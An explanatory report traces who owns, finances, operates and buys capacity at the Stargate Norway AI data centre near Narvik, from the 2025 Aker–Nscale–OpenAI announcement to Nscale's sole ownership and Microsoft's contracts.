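# Who owns, runs and controls the Stargate Norway data centre near Narvik

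## What is Stargate Norway, and what is being built at Kvandal?

Stargate Norway is an AI data centre under construction at Kvandal, near the village of Bjerkvik in Narvik municipality, northern Norway. Three companies announced it on 31 July 2025: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing capacity; and Aker, a Norwegian investment group controlled by the industrialist Kjell Inge Røkke. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described the site as the company's first data centre initiative in Europe. Nscale was to design and build it, and a 50/50 joint venture between Nscale and Aker was to own it. OpenAI expected to be an "initial offtaker", meaning a customer that commits to buy computing capacity from the project without owning it.

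Most of those roles have since changed. Nscale took over Aker's half in March 2026, and in April Microsoft took the capacity that OpenAI had been discussing. The project also involves Nvidia, which designs the GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do the computing, and Nordkraft, the regional energy group that connects the site to the grid. Nvidia invested in Nscale in the funding round that Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported. Nordkraft set up a company with Nscale in July 2026 to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

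Descriptions of the site often lag behind these changes. The research group Epoch AI lists it as *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, while *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still named OpenAI as the customer in September.

### Model weights in someone else's building

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the restrictions the developer puts on its own service. Copying leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed. The servers that answer users' requests must hold the weights in memory, so a company that runs its best model at Kvandal would be putting a copy of perhaps its most valuable asset in a building someone else owns.

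It is unclear whether that will happen. In Nscale's announcement of the April 2026 deal, the Microsoft executive Jon Tinter spoke of serving Microsoft's customers in Europe and of "the next generation of AI workloads", but did not name a model.

Control over model weights can be physical or administrative, and different people may hold each kind. Physical control is the ability to enter the halls and touch, remove, disconnect or switch off the equipment. Administrative control is the ability to log in to, configure, update or read the machines, or to grant others that ability. For example, a technician with a key card may have no password, while an engineer in another country may be able to reconfigure every server without visiting the site.

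Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale's *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025), which they prepared for the Norwegian Competition Authority before forming the joint venture, describes three ways for a company to get access to GPUs. It can install them on its own premises, install them elsewhere, for example in a data centre, or use GPUs that a third party makes available. In colocation, the customer puts its own servers in someone else's building, and the landlord supplies space, power and cooling. Under GPU-as-a-service, the provider buys, installs and maintains the chips, and the customer pays for time on them over the internet.

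According to the filing, customers rent because chips and electricity are expensive and a provider can spread the cost over several customers. Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale also noted in the filing that, in general, customers who rent servers and storage no longer need physical access to the data centre, because the provider maintains and services the equipment. This is convenient, but it also affects security, because it gives the provider's staff a routine reason to handle the machines that hold a customer's data.

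Nscale is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out large clusters of AI chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) described its "bare-metal" clusters, which come without preinstalled software so that customers can set up their own, and a service for customers who would rather not configure anything. An Nscale trade mark application in the Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/009* (2026) lists colocation, hardware rental, server administration and GPU cloud services as separate items. The application only shows what Nscale might want to sell and is not evidence of what the Kvandal contract covers.

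A data centre has several layers, each of which can have its own owner or operator. These are the land; the building and its cooling; the substation, cables and transformers that supply electricity; the chips, in networked servers; the software, from the operating system to the programs that assign jobs; and the model weights. A statement such as "Nscale owns Stargate Norway" may apply to only some of these layers.

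### The site and its electricity

The halls stand in the Skoglund industrial area, on a fenced plot that Narvik's municipal council zoned for a data centre in April 2021. The site's attraction is cheap power. Nscale (2025) said in its launch release that abundant hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission capacity keep prices well below the European average.

Three organisations are involved in supplying the site's power. Statnett, the state-owned company that runs Norway's transmission grid, delivers electricity to its own Kvandal substation. From there it goes to the Skoglund substation, which Nordkraft's subsidiary Nordkraft Industrinett completed in early 2024. Aaktik Digital's licence application for the last stretch, *Søknad om anleggskonsesjon for 33 kV kabler og mellomspenningsanlegg* (2025), describes underground cables running a few hundred metres from Skoglund to the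 halls, where transformers reduce the voltage from 33,000 to 415 volts.

Aaktik Digital became Aker Nscale and kept the same organisation number. In December 2025 the Norwegian energy regulator, NVE, licensed Aker Nscale to build, own and run everything on the halls' side of the point where the cables leave the Skoglund substation (NVE, 2025). Whoever operates that substation can presumably cut power to the whole site, but that would not give them access to the buildings or the data. The licence lapses unless the company has the electrical plant finished and running within two years of the licence becoming final, though it can apply for more time (NVE, *Anleggskonsesjon*, 2025).

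A second, much larger power connection is planned, which was originally meant to supply a green ammonia plant. In *Endringer i prosjekt*, an email from Nordkraft to the regulator, Olsen (2025) explained that the ammonia project was on hold and that Aker Nscale had taken over. In March 2026, NVE (2026) approved a new 420-kilovolt substation at Skoglund, estimated to cost about 614 million kroner, with Aker Nscale as its only customer.

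Nscale has a contract with the Swedish utility Vattenfall for a significant part of the first phase's electricity needs from 2027 to 2031, according to Blackridge Research's *Vattenfall and Nscale Sign Long-Term Renewable Power Deal*. Nscale also wants to reduce the site's electricity use. Seglsten (2026), in *Nscale vil kjøle ned datasenteret i Narvik med sjøvann*, reported a proposal to cool the site with seawater, using a pumping station and heat exchangers by the boat harbour in Bjerkvik.

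### Planned, contracted and built

The July 2025 plan called for 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026 and 230 megawatts (MW) of capacity, with an ambition to add another 290 MW. Nscale put the partners' commitment at about $1 billion for a first phase of 20 MW, less than a tenth of the planned 230 MW. It said the site could grow tenfold "as customer contracts are secured".

Other figures have appeared since, but they are hard to compare because they measure different things. Statnett has reserved 230 MW of grid capacity for the site, which limits how much electricity the data centre may draw but doesn't show how many halls exist. Another 290 MW was an application in Statnett's queue when Olsen wrote in December 2025. If Statnett grants it, the total will be 520 MW. Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) reported that the site could expand *to* 290 MW, but OpenAI's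 and Nscale's announcements and Olsen's email all describe the 290 MW as an addition.

Site power includes the IT power that reaches the servers, plus the power for cooling, fans and other equipment. Aaktik Digital applied for two data centres with IT loads of 25 and 75 MW, and equated the combined 100 MW with about 130 MW of electrical load. At that ratio, the full 230 MW reservation would leave about 177 MW for the servers.

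The building contracts add up to the 100 MW, a little over half of what the grid reservation could support. Sentia (2025), the listed parent of the contractor Hent, announced a preliminary agreement in November 2025 for a 25 MW building, one of several planned for the site. A month later Sentia (2025) announced the full contract, covering the building and its infrastructure. In June 2026 Sentia (2026) reported a preliminary agreement for two further buildings totalling 75 MW, and on 2 September Sentia (2026) announced that Hent had signed the contract. Work has started, according to Fenstad, and Hent plans to finish in 2027.

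Funding for the remainder is less certain. Nscale (2026) announced $790 million of committed loans in May. It also announced a loan facility of the same size for another 115 MW, but the banks have not committed to provide that money.

The best outside evidence of what has been built comes from satellite images. Epoch AI examined one from 5 July 2026. Cooling equipment on one building looked complete, and installation was continuing on a second and apparently on a third. The second building had concrete pads for backup generators, but no generators were visible. Epoch AI concluded that nothing was operating yet, but projected that two buildings would be fully operational by the end of 2026, with 92 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 265,000 H100s. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip, used here as a unit of computing capacity, that performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ simple (8-bit) operations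 a second.

Epoch AI's figure of 265,000 is in H100 equivalents, not actual chips. The April agreement with Microsoft provides for more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs, according to National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*. Dividing one number by the other gives nearly nine H100s per Rubin chip, so Epoch AI's estimate may well be the Microsoft order in different units. Because chips differ in power and the original announcement did not specify which Nvidia chip would be used, going from 100,000 GPUs to 30,000 need not mean that the site will do less computing.

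Epoch AI's date looks too early. An Nscale spokesperson told National Technology News in May that completion had moved past the end of 2026 to make room for the Rubin chips, a decision the company said it had made jointly with Microsoft. According to a photo caption in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026), the first Narvik data centre will be ready in 2027, which is also when Blackridge Research expects operations to begin. The 92 MW figure is also hard to match to Hent's buildings. The first has only 25 MW and the other two share 75 MW, so no pair adds up to 92 MW unless those two are very unequal in size. The estimate is probably useful as a guide to the scale of the first deployment, but not to what will be running at New Year.

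### The leaks and the fire were at Glomfjord

In October 2026 several outlets reported trouble at an Nscale site in Norway. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) mentioned cooling leaks, regulatory hurdles and a fire at "another facility in Norway" without naming it. A reader who knew only of Stargate Norway could easily have assumed it was Kvandal.

The delayed site was Glomfjord, Nscale's older site, more than 200 kilometres to the south-west. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026), summarising an investigation by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, reports that a transformer fire there destroyed switchgear in December 2025. The cooling system also leaked, and repairs took a few weeks. Restrictions from local authorities slowed the work further. The project was running about six months late, with 6.4 of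 a planned 30 MW in service. The accommodation barge for construction workers described in Wilkins's *Major Data Center Developer Rents Floating Prison Barge* (2026) also fits Glomfjord, because Wilkins gives the facility's size as 30 MW and ServerNews mentions a floating hotel for builders there. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* lists Glomfjord and Narvik as separate sites.

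Nscale started building at Kvandal without a required analysis of how others could use the site's waste heat. Norwegian rules require this analysis for any data centre of more than 2 MW, and it must be approved before construction starts. Inga Nordberg, director at the regulator NVE, called the failure serious and a breach of the Energy Act, Teknisk Ukeblad reported on 29 September 2026. NVE had raised the matter with Nscale in the summer. It then ordered the company to deliver the analysis by 15 November and warned of a coercive fine if it did not. In the July 2025 announcement, the partners had promised to make the site's excess heat available to low-carbon businesses in the region.

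### Changes of role, July 2025 to July 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Aker, Nscale and OpenAI announce the project, with Aker and Nscale as equal owners and OpenAI as intended offtaker |
| September 2025 | Microsoft signs a five-year, $6.2 billion contract for part of the capacity (SiliconANGLE) |
| October 2025 | Aker and Nscale become equal owners of the joint venture Aker Nscale |
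| March 2026 | Nscale takes over Aker's half |
| April 2026 | Microsoft takes the capacity that OpenAI had been discussing |
| July 2026 | Nscale and Nordkraft set up Nordscale Operations to manage the facilities (Telecompaper) |

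## Who owns the land and the data halls?

Nscale's corporate group very probably owns both the land and the data halls. Since 27 March 2026 it has owned all of Aker Nscale, the joint venture formed to hold the site. Nscale and Aker had each owned half of the venture since October 2025. Before that, companies jointly owned by Aker and Nordkraft held the site.

The evidence covers who owns the companies, but it does not establish which company holds the title to the plot at Kvandal, or whether that company owns the plot outright or leases it.

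### Before the joint venture

Nordkraft began preparing plots for data centres in 2018, under the name Powered Land. It wanted to attract industry that would use northern Norway's electricity locally, because exports of that power were creating jobs in neighbouring countries instead. In 2022 it partnered with Aker, according to Nordkraft's *Salg av Aker Narvik-aksjer gir tilleggsutbytte for eierne* (2025), and the two companies began preparing the Skoglund plot. They looked for customers in ammonia and hydrogen before returning to data centres.

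By the summer of 2025 the partners held their sites through two limited companies, Powered Land AS and Aaktik Digital AS. Aker Narvik Holding owned 80% of each, and Nordkraft owned 20%. In their August 2025 filing, Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale listed nine companies that Aker Narvik Holding owned through these stakes, with "ownership to sites" that could suit data centres. The list includes Kvandal. Aker Narvik Holding's parent was Aker Horizons, Aker's listed green energy business. Kjell Inge Røkke controls Aker through his own holding company, The Resource Group TRG.

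Powered Land probably held the land. At the end of 2024, Aaktik Digital, since renamed Aker Nscale, had no fixed assets and total assets of only 15,319 kroner, according to its online company profile, *AKER NSCALE AS*. The parent's profile, *AKER NARVIK HOLDING AS*, lists fixed assets of about 613 million kroner. The parent's only recorded shareholdings were the two site companies, so Powered Land presumably accounts for most of that sum. Aker Nscale's profile still lists two shareholders, with 80% and 20%, but those figures date from June 2025, before the joint venture.

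Nordkraft completed the sale of both its stakes to Aker Narvik Holding on 8 October 2025. It did not give a price, but its board proposed an extra dividend of 125 million kroner because of the sale. Its chief executive, Eirik Frantzen, said that Nordkraft does not invest in data centres and had achieved its aim of increasing local power consumption. Narvik municipality owns 35.6% of Nordkraft, so the sale ended the municipality's indirect interest of about 7% in the site companies.

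Nordscale Operations' job is to manage the facilities, according to StorageNewsletter's *Nscale and Nordkraft Enter Strategic Partnership to Support Data Center Operations* (2026), so Nordkraft's later stake in that company is not a share in the land or the halls.

### How Aker and Nscale set up the joint venture

On 10 August 2025, Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale notified the Norwegian Competition Authority that they planned to take joint control of Aker Narvik DC DA, Aker Narvik GPU DA and Aker Narvik JV AS. In competition law, two companies have joint control of a business when each can block its major decisions, such as the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Joint control does not require both to be involved from day to day, and under the July plan Nscale alone was to design and build the site.

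The letters at the end of the names show each company's legal form. An AS is an ordinary limited company, whose shareholders can lose only what they have put in. A DA is a partnership with divided liability, meaning each partner is liable for its own share of the partnership's debts, with no upper limit. Large companies usually make a limited subsidiary the partner to protect the parent company from those debts. For tax purposes, a DA's profits and losses go straight to the partners, which can be useful for a data centre because it is likely to make losses in its first years.

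"DC" presumably stands for data centre, which would mean the partners intended one partnership to own the halls and another to own the chips. This split would make commercial sense because a building lasts for decades while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so different lenders may want to finance them on different terms. It would also let the partners rent halls to a customer that brought its own chips. However, this is only an inference from the two partnerships' names, and the joint venture's contracts are not public.

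It is also unclear how much of the August plan for three entities the partners carried out. When the joint venture closed, Aker announced a single new company, "Aker Nscale". The company now registered under that name is the former Aaktik Digital, which was not one of the three entities in the August notification. Its registered purpose is to secure plots, build grid connections and other general infrastructure on them, and take equity stakes in data centre projects there. This purpose would fit a company that looks after the site while separate companies own the halls or the chips. The partners may have added Aaktik Digital to the three planned entities or simplified the structure.

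#### What the partners committed

The two partners probably committed about $1 billion in total to the first 20 MW, although some press reports counted $1 billion each. Nscale wrote in its launch release that "both parties have committed approximately USD 1 billion", including upwards of $250 million in equity "on a 100% basis", with each partner contributing equally. "On a 100% basis" means that the figure covers the whole project rather than one partner's half.

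Each partner therefore owed more than $125 million in equity. The remaining $750 million or so would presumably have come from loans, but the partners did not name a lender at the time.

#### The closing

The partners completed the joint venture on 13 October 2025 (Aker, 2025). Its head office was to be at Fornebu, outside Oslo, with operational teams in Narvik. Kristian Røkke, Kjell Inge Røkke's son, became chief executive.

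Aker was by then also a shareholder in Nscale. In September it had committed $285 million to Nscale's Series B funding round in return for 9.3% of the company. From the beginning, Aker could also convert its half of the joint venture into more Nscale shares if Nscale later listed on a stock exchange.

### Aker exchanges its half for Nscale shares

Aker made the swap without waiting for a listing. On 9 March 2026, Aker (2026) announced that it would transfer its half of the joint venture to Nscale as part of Nscale's Series C funding round. Aker would also invest $350 million in cash and receive the full earn-out, the extra shares that the 2025 agreement had made conditional. Nscale would own the whole joint venture company, "directly or through affiliates", and the joint venture agreement would end. On 27 March, Aker (2026) reported that the transfer, investment and earn-out were complete.

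Affiliates may be mentioned because a DA needs at least two partners. If the planned partnerships exist, two or more companies in Nscale's group must own them together.

In return for the cash, the joint venture stake and the earn-out, Aker came to own about 27.3% of Nscale's existing share capital. Its fully diluted stake rose from 9.3% to about 23.9%. The fully diluted figure is lower because it also counts the shares Nscale would have to issue if everyone with options or convertible securities used them.

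Aker's economic interest in the halls is the share of their value that would ultimately reach Aker. The table calculates this on a fully diluted basis by adding the stake Aker held directly to the one it held through Nscale. It treats the joint venture as the sole owner of the halls. It also counts the full 50% as Aker's, because under the July plan wholly owned Aker subsidiaries would hold that half.

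| Date | Held directly | Held through Nscale | Aker's total interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | 50% | 9.3% × 50% = 4.65% | 54.65% |
| 27 March 2026 | None | 23.9% × 100% = 23.9% | 23.9% |

Aker's interest in Narvik fell by more than half, but it was well paid for the reduction. At the funding round's valuation of $14.6 billion, $350 million in cash buys about 2.4% of Nscale. Aker had earlier said that the earn-out could add 2.9 percentage points to its original 9.3% holding, taking it to 12.2%. The cash, the earn-out and the original holding together account for 14.6% of Nscale. The remaining 9.3 points or so of Aker's holding must have come from the joint venture stake, and were worth about $1.4 billion at that valuation. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because new shares issued in the round would have diluted Aker's older ones.

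Aker's control over Narvik changed more than its economic interest. As a joint venture partner, Aker could block major decisions about the site, but that power ended with the joint venture agreement. Aker now has votes in a parent company with projects in several countries. Its chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, is vice chair of Nscale's board, but he is one of several directors, and under English law he owes his duty to the company rather than to Aker. Aker's announcements mention no veto over decisions about Narvik and no right to choose Eriksen's successor on the board, though a shareholders' agreement could contain either. Kristian Røkke stepped down as chief executive of Aker Nscale and became an adviser to Nscale.

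### Does Nscale own the land or lease it?

The best evidence suggests that Nscale owns the land. In September 2025, Aker (2025) announced that it was paying for its Series B shares partly in cash and partly with "a portion of the Narvik land portfolio", which would then go to the joint venture. The joint venture was to receive all the sites in Aker's Narvik portfolio. Bloomberg described the contribution more specifically as the land where the data centre would be built. If the partners followed this plan, the Kvandal plot went into the joint venture in October 2025 and came under Nscale's sole ownership in March 2026.

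Aker gave Nscale some of the land in exchange for shares, probably to balance the two sides' contributions. Once Nordkraft had left, Aker owned all the sites, so without that land Nscale would have needed to put in considerably more money to earn an equal half. Aker did not publish how much of the $285 million was land, so the figure can't be used to value the plot.

None of this proves title. The filing's phrase "ownership to sites" could cover a long ground lease, which is common in Norway. There could also be a lease within Nscale's own group. If one subsidiary owns the plot and another owns the halls, the second would need a right to use the land, most likely through a lease.

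The electricity licence that NVE granted to Aker Nscale AS, which runs until December 2075, is good evidence of who is meant to own the electrical plant, but not of who owns the land under it. One condition requires the company to tell affected landowners before it starts work. This reads like a standard term, and it would make sense for cables that leave the plot, so it isn't a sign that someone else owns Skoglund.

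The licence restricts how Nscale can rearrange its companies. Aker Nscale AS must run the electrical plant itself. If another company takes over responsibility for operating the plant, the licence must move to that company. NVE must also approve any arrangement in which one company owns the plant and another operates it. Aker's exit would not by itself have triggered these rules, because the same company kept the licence when its owners changed.

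An extract from Norway's land register, which anyone can order, would answer most of the remaining questions. The register lists who holds title to each plot and any mortgages and registered leases on it. However, Norwegian property owners often hold a plot through a separate company and sell that company's shares, which leaves the register entry unchanged. Aker's site companies appear to be set up this way, so the registered owner of Kvandal may still be a small company with an old, unfamiliar name.

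### Who owns Nscale?

Nscale Global Holdings Limited, which made the Narvik agreements with Aker, is no longer the company at the top of the group. Rijo (2026) reported in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, based on Nscale's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that a newer English company, Nscale Limited, became its parent in May 2026. Nscale Limited was formed in December 2025 as DSNS Holdings. It also became the parent of Arkon Energy, the Australian company from which Nscale split off. The Narvik halls are therefore at the bottom of a chain that runs from Nscale Limited through Nscale Global Holdings to one or more subsidiaries.

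Aker was Nscale's largest shareholder after the March transaction, but its percentage stake has since fallen because Nscale keeps issuing shares. In mid-March Nscale agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation, a US company, and Aker (2026) said Nscale would pay partly in its own shares. Aker expected this to reduce its holding to about 22.7% fully diluted, or 25.8% of the share capital. In its first-quarter results, Aker (2026) put the fully diluted figure at 22.8% and valued the holding at 32 billion kroner, which made Nscale its second-largest asset, after the oil company Aker BP.

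That figure is from May 2026 and may be out of date. In September, Nscale agreed more than $3 billion of convertible financing, including $2 billion from Nvidia, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Investors can exchange this financing for shares, which would reduce the other shareholders' percentages. US rules require a prospectus to list the holders of more than 5% of a company's shares, so Nscale's amended prospectus of 12 November 2026 should contain a newer figure for Aker's stake.

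Whether Aker holds 25.8% of Nscale or slightly less could matter. An English company needs 75% of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, for example to change its articles of association, so a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can block one. If Aker's shares carry ordinary votes, it was just above that threshold in the spring, and a modest further dilution would take it below. Aker could use such a block to stop changes to Nscale's constitution, but not to decide anything about the halls in Narvik.

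Nscale's founder and chief executive, Josh Payne, may have at least as much influence as Aker. In January 2026 Nscale Global Holdings filed a corrected notice naming Payne as a person with significant control, according to the filing history in Companies House's *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED*. British law uses that term for anyone with more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or with comparable power over it, such as the right to appoint most of the board. The entry doesn't show which of these applied to Payne, and it predates the Series C round and the new parent company.

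The board has changed too. Eriksen joined on 8 October 2025, the day Nordkraft completed its sale. On 25 February 2026 three directors left and three others replaced them: Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta; Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo; and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister.

#### The planned stock market listing

Nscale filed publicly for a listing on the New York Stock Exchange on 18 September 2026. Before the listing, Nscale Limited is to become a public company named Nscale plc. Every ordinary share will then carry one vote, and only Nvidia will hold a class of non-voting shares, Rijo reported. The founder would not get the extra votes per share that many technology companies give their founders. Directors and almost all existing shareholders are expected to agree not to sell their shares for 180 days.

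EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the amended prospectus still left the price range and the number of shares blank. The share of Nscale that new investors would own therefore can't be calculated yet.

Nscale has since postponed the listing until 2027, most likely March, according to Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026). The 4 December report lists wavering investor confidence and construction problems at sites in Britain and Norway among the reasons. The delay doesn't affect ownership at Narvik, but it would have under the original agreement, which made Aker's right to convert its half depend on a listing. Without the March 2026 swap, Aker would still be an equal owner.

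### The $790 million loan

Nscale borrows for the halls separately from its other business. The loan it announced in May 2026 is "senior secured project financing" for a 108 MW data centre, according to *Latham Advises on Nscale's US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026), published by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Nscale on the loan. The lenders have priority over lower-ranking creditors ("senior") and a claim on particular assets ("secured"). In project financing, lenders rely mainly on the income and assets of one project for repayment, and the borrower is usually a company set up for that project. Neither Nscale nor the law firm named the borrower, whose identity would be a strong clue to which company owns the halls.

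The lenders are four banks (ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea and SEB) and Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export finance agency. They have committed a $725 million term loan, which the borrower repays on a schedule, and a $65 million revolving facility, which it can draw, repay and draw again. Goldman Sachs structured the deal.

The same agreement includes an option to enlarge the loan by a further $790 million, known as an accordion, which the lenders have not committed to fund. Nscale wants to use this money to add 115 MW, which would bring the site to 223 MW, close to the whole of Statnett's grid reservation.

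The loan appears to cover the buildings and their equipment, but not the chips. It comes to about $7 million per megawatt, while the partners' 2025 budget of $1 billion for 20 MW came to $50 million per megawatt. Nscale has probably added some of its own money, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Most likely, the earlier budget included chips and the loan does not. Latham & Watkins' description of the data centre as "designed to house" GPUs is consistent with this.

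Dina reported that Nscale's total debt was $137.4 million at the end of June, so it had drawn at most about a sixth of the $790 million Narvik loan by then. Its total debt had risen to $5.5 billion by the end of September. Even if Nscale had drawn the whole Narvik loan by then, the loan would account for only about a seventh of that debt.

The parties have not published which assets secure the loan. Lenders to a project like this normally take a mortgage over the property, a pledge over the shares in the project company, and rights over its bank accounts and main contracts. With such security, the borrower still owns the halls as long as it keeps to the loan terms, but it usually needs the lenders' consent to sell them.

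## Did OpenAI ever become a customer, and who has the capacity now?

OpenAI never became a customer at Kvandal. It discussed renting about half of the planned 230 MW from Nscale, but the companies did not reach an agreement. Microsoft has the capacity instead. It signed a binding contract for part of the site in September 2025, and in April 2026 it also took the part OpenAI had discussed.

OpenAI may still use the site, because it can rent computing capacity from Microsoft. It has said it intends to do this in Norway but has not announced an order. No public source places the weights of any frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) at Kvandal.

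### What OpenAI committed to in July 2025

OpenAI described its role in one sentence of the launch announcement, writing that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", with an option to scale up over time under OpenAI for Countries, its international infrastructure programme. Companies tend to write this way before they have signed anything. A purchase contract needs a quantity, a price, a start date and a term, and OpenAI mentioned none of these for its share of the site. Without a signed contract, the option to scale up is only a plan, not a right to buy more on agreed terms.

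Nscale's launch release is further evidence of this, because it made the site's growth depend on customer contracts that did not exist yet. OpenAI and Nscale may have had an unpublished letter of intent, but such letters rarely oblige anyone to buy.

| Arrangement | What it gives the customer | Who has it at Kvandal |
|---|---|---|
| Stated interest | Nothing it can enforce | OpenAI, from July 2025 |
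| Offtake contract | Reserved capacity at an agreed price for a fixed term | Microsoft, since September 2025 |
| Lease | Possession of a hall or floor space for a fixed term | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
| Equity stake | A share of the profits, and usually votes | Nscale, which shared ownership with Aker until March 2026 |

An offtake contract normally requires the provider to reserve the agreed capacity for the customer, deliver it by a set date and keep the machines working for a minimum share of the time. If the provider fails, it pays compensation. According to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026), Nscale's customer contracts set delivery milestones and service requirements, with penalties for delay.

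Customers with sensitive data usually also negotiate security terms, which can cover staff background checks, destruction of failed disks, prompt notice of any break-in, and the right to send auditors. Neither Microsoft nor Nscale has published such terms for Narvik.

An offtaker (a customer that contracts for capacity) does not acquire the land or the halls, or authority over the staff. If a guard lets in a visitor without checking their identity, the customer can complain, claim damages or perhaps end the contract, but it can't dismiss the guard. OpenAI had no contract, so a complaint from it would have had no legal force.

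Much of the early coverage treated OpenAI's interest as a deal. Bloomberg described OpenAI as "an anchor customer" in September 2025, and SiliconANGLE reported that Nscale had "inked a deal" to build the data centre for OpenAI. The SiliconANGLE article is weak evidence because it dated the deal to June rather than July and gave the number of chips as 10,000 rather than 100,000. The misreading is understandable because the project carried OpenAI's Stargate brand, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said at the launch that Narvik offered the right conditions for bringing Stargate to Europe.

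### Microsoft's two agreements

On 17 September 2025, seven weeks after the launch, Aker (2025) announced that it and Nscale had signed "a binding five-year customer agreement" with Microsoft, worth about $6.2 billion. Nscale and Aker were to deliver the capacity in stages, beginning in 2026. Aker published the announcement as inside information under the EU's market abuse rules, which prohibit misleading investors, so it is strong evidence that the contract exists. Aker disclosed little about the contents, describing them only as "standard commercial terms and safeguards".

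A binding contract also helps pay for construction. Aker expected the cash flow from Microsoft to support the project's capital spending, and lenders can rely on a signed contract more than on a statement of interest. When Nscale announced its $790 million loan for Narvik in May 2026, it said the financing followed its "recently signed agreement", presumably the one it had signed with Microsoft the month before.

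The first contract covers about 52,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, according to an October release by Nscale (2025). At $6.2 billion, that comes to about $119,000 per GPU over five years, or $2.70 per hour of continuous use. Space, cooling and electricity alone would cost far less, so Microsoft is very probably paying to use the chips, not just to house its own.

On 14 April 2026, Nscale announced that it had expanded its agreement with Microsoft by more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs, for delivery in 2027, but it did not publish a price. By then Nscale had taken over Aker's half of the joint venture, and it described Narvik as a project "solely managed by Nscale". Microsoft therefore now deals with one company at the site instead of the original two.

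#### How much of the site does Microsoft have?

Microsoft has probably reserved most of the 230 MW, though neither it nor Nscale has published the share in megawatts. At Loughton, in Essex, England, Nscale planned to run about 23,000 GB300 chips on 50 MW, or about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 52,000 chips in Microsoft's first Narvik order would need roughly 113 MW. This is between half and two-thirds of the planned capacity at Kvandal, depending on whether the Loughton figure includes power for cooling. The Rubin order would take up much of the rest.

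The two orders together would not fit into the three buildings Hent is contracted to build, which have a combined capacity of 100 MW. Either Microsoft's capacity depends partly on halls that Nscale has not yet ordered, or the Rubin chips will replace some of the GB300s. Nscale wrote that the April agreement "adds" chips, which favours the first explanation. But Nscale also delayed the site's completion to make room for the Rubin chips, which would make sense if it had changed what goes into the first halls.

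Narvik is a fairly small part of what Microsoft has agreed to buy from Nscale. Microsoft's contracts across all Nscale sites allow for payments of up to about $43.8 billion through December 2033, according to EconoTimes' summary of Nscale's September 2026 filing for a stock market listing. The first Narvik contract is about a seventh of that total.

### Why OpenAI did not sign

News of OpenAI's withdrawal came alongside news of the Microsoft expansion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been in talks about capacity at Narvik but had not reached an agreement with Nscale. Quartz, citing CNBC, added that OpenAI had wanted to lease about half of the site and that Microsoft stepped in when OpenAI and Nscale failed to finalise terms.

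Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but they are credible because they agree with each other and with OpenAI's own account. In that account, OpenAI talks about getting capacity from Microsoft and does not mention a contract with Nscale.

#### OpenAI's explanation

In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. An OpenAI spokesperson said renting through Microsoft was more financially efficient because it fell under these existing commitments, according to W.Media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal*.

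If OpenAI bought $1 billion of computing capacity in Norway from Nscale, it would still have to spend the full $250 billion it has committed to Microsoft. If it rented the same machines through Azure, the $1 billion would count towards that commitment. Microsoft would presumably charge a margin on top of Nscale's price, but OpenAI could still spend less overall.

This explains why OpenAI prefers the new arrangement, but not why the talks failed. The $250 billion commitment became public in October 2025, about six months before the April announcement, so OpenAI either kept negotiating with Nscale anyway or lost interest well before the announcement. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans more generally at the time. About a week before the announcement, it had paused Stargate UK, another project with Nscale, citing energy costs and regulation. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project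 hit the rocks?* reported that OpenAI declined to comment on whether similar concerns applied in Norway. Energy costs are an unlikely reason, because cheap power was Narvik's main attraction.

An older restriction in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft probably wasn't the obstacle either. When OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, Microsoft still had a right of first refusal on its compute, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in the October agreement (Microsoft, 2025), which left OpenAI free to sign with Nscale.

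#### Nscale's explanation

Nscale has not given a public reason. In the April release, its chief executive, Josh Payne, attributed the expansion to strong customer demand and did not mention OpenAI. The talks may have broken down over price, the delivery date, the choice of chip or the guarantees that Nscale's lenders wanted, but no published evidence favours any one of these.

#### Did OpenAI say it would use Narvik through Microsoft?

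OpenAI came close to saying this. Its spokesperson told ITPro that the company was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and, referring to Microsoft, that "we will work with them to access compute in Norway". The spokesperson referred to Norway in general, where Microsoft also has other data centres, but was answering questions about Narvik, so OpenAI probably had Narvik in mind.

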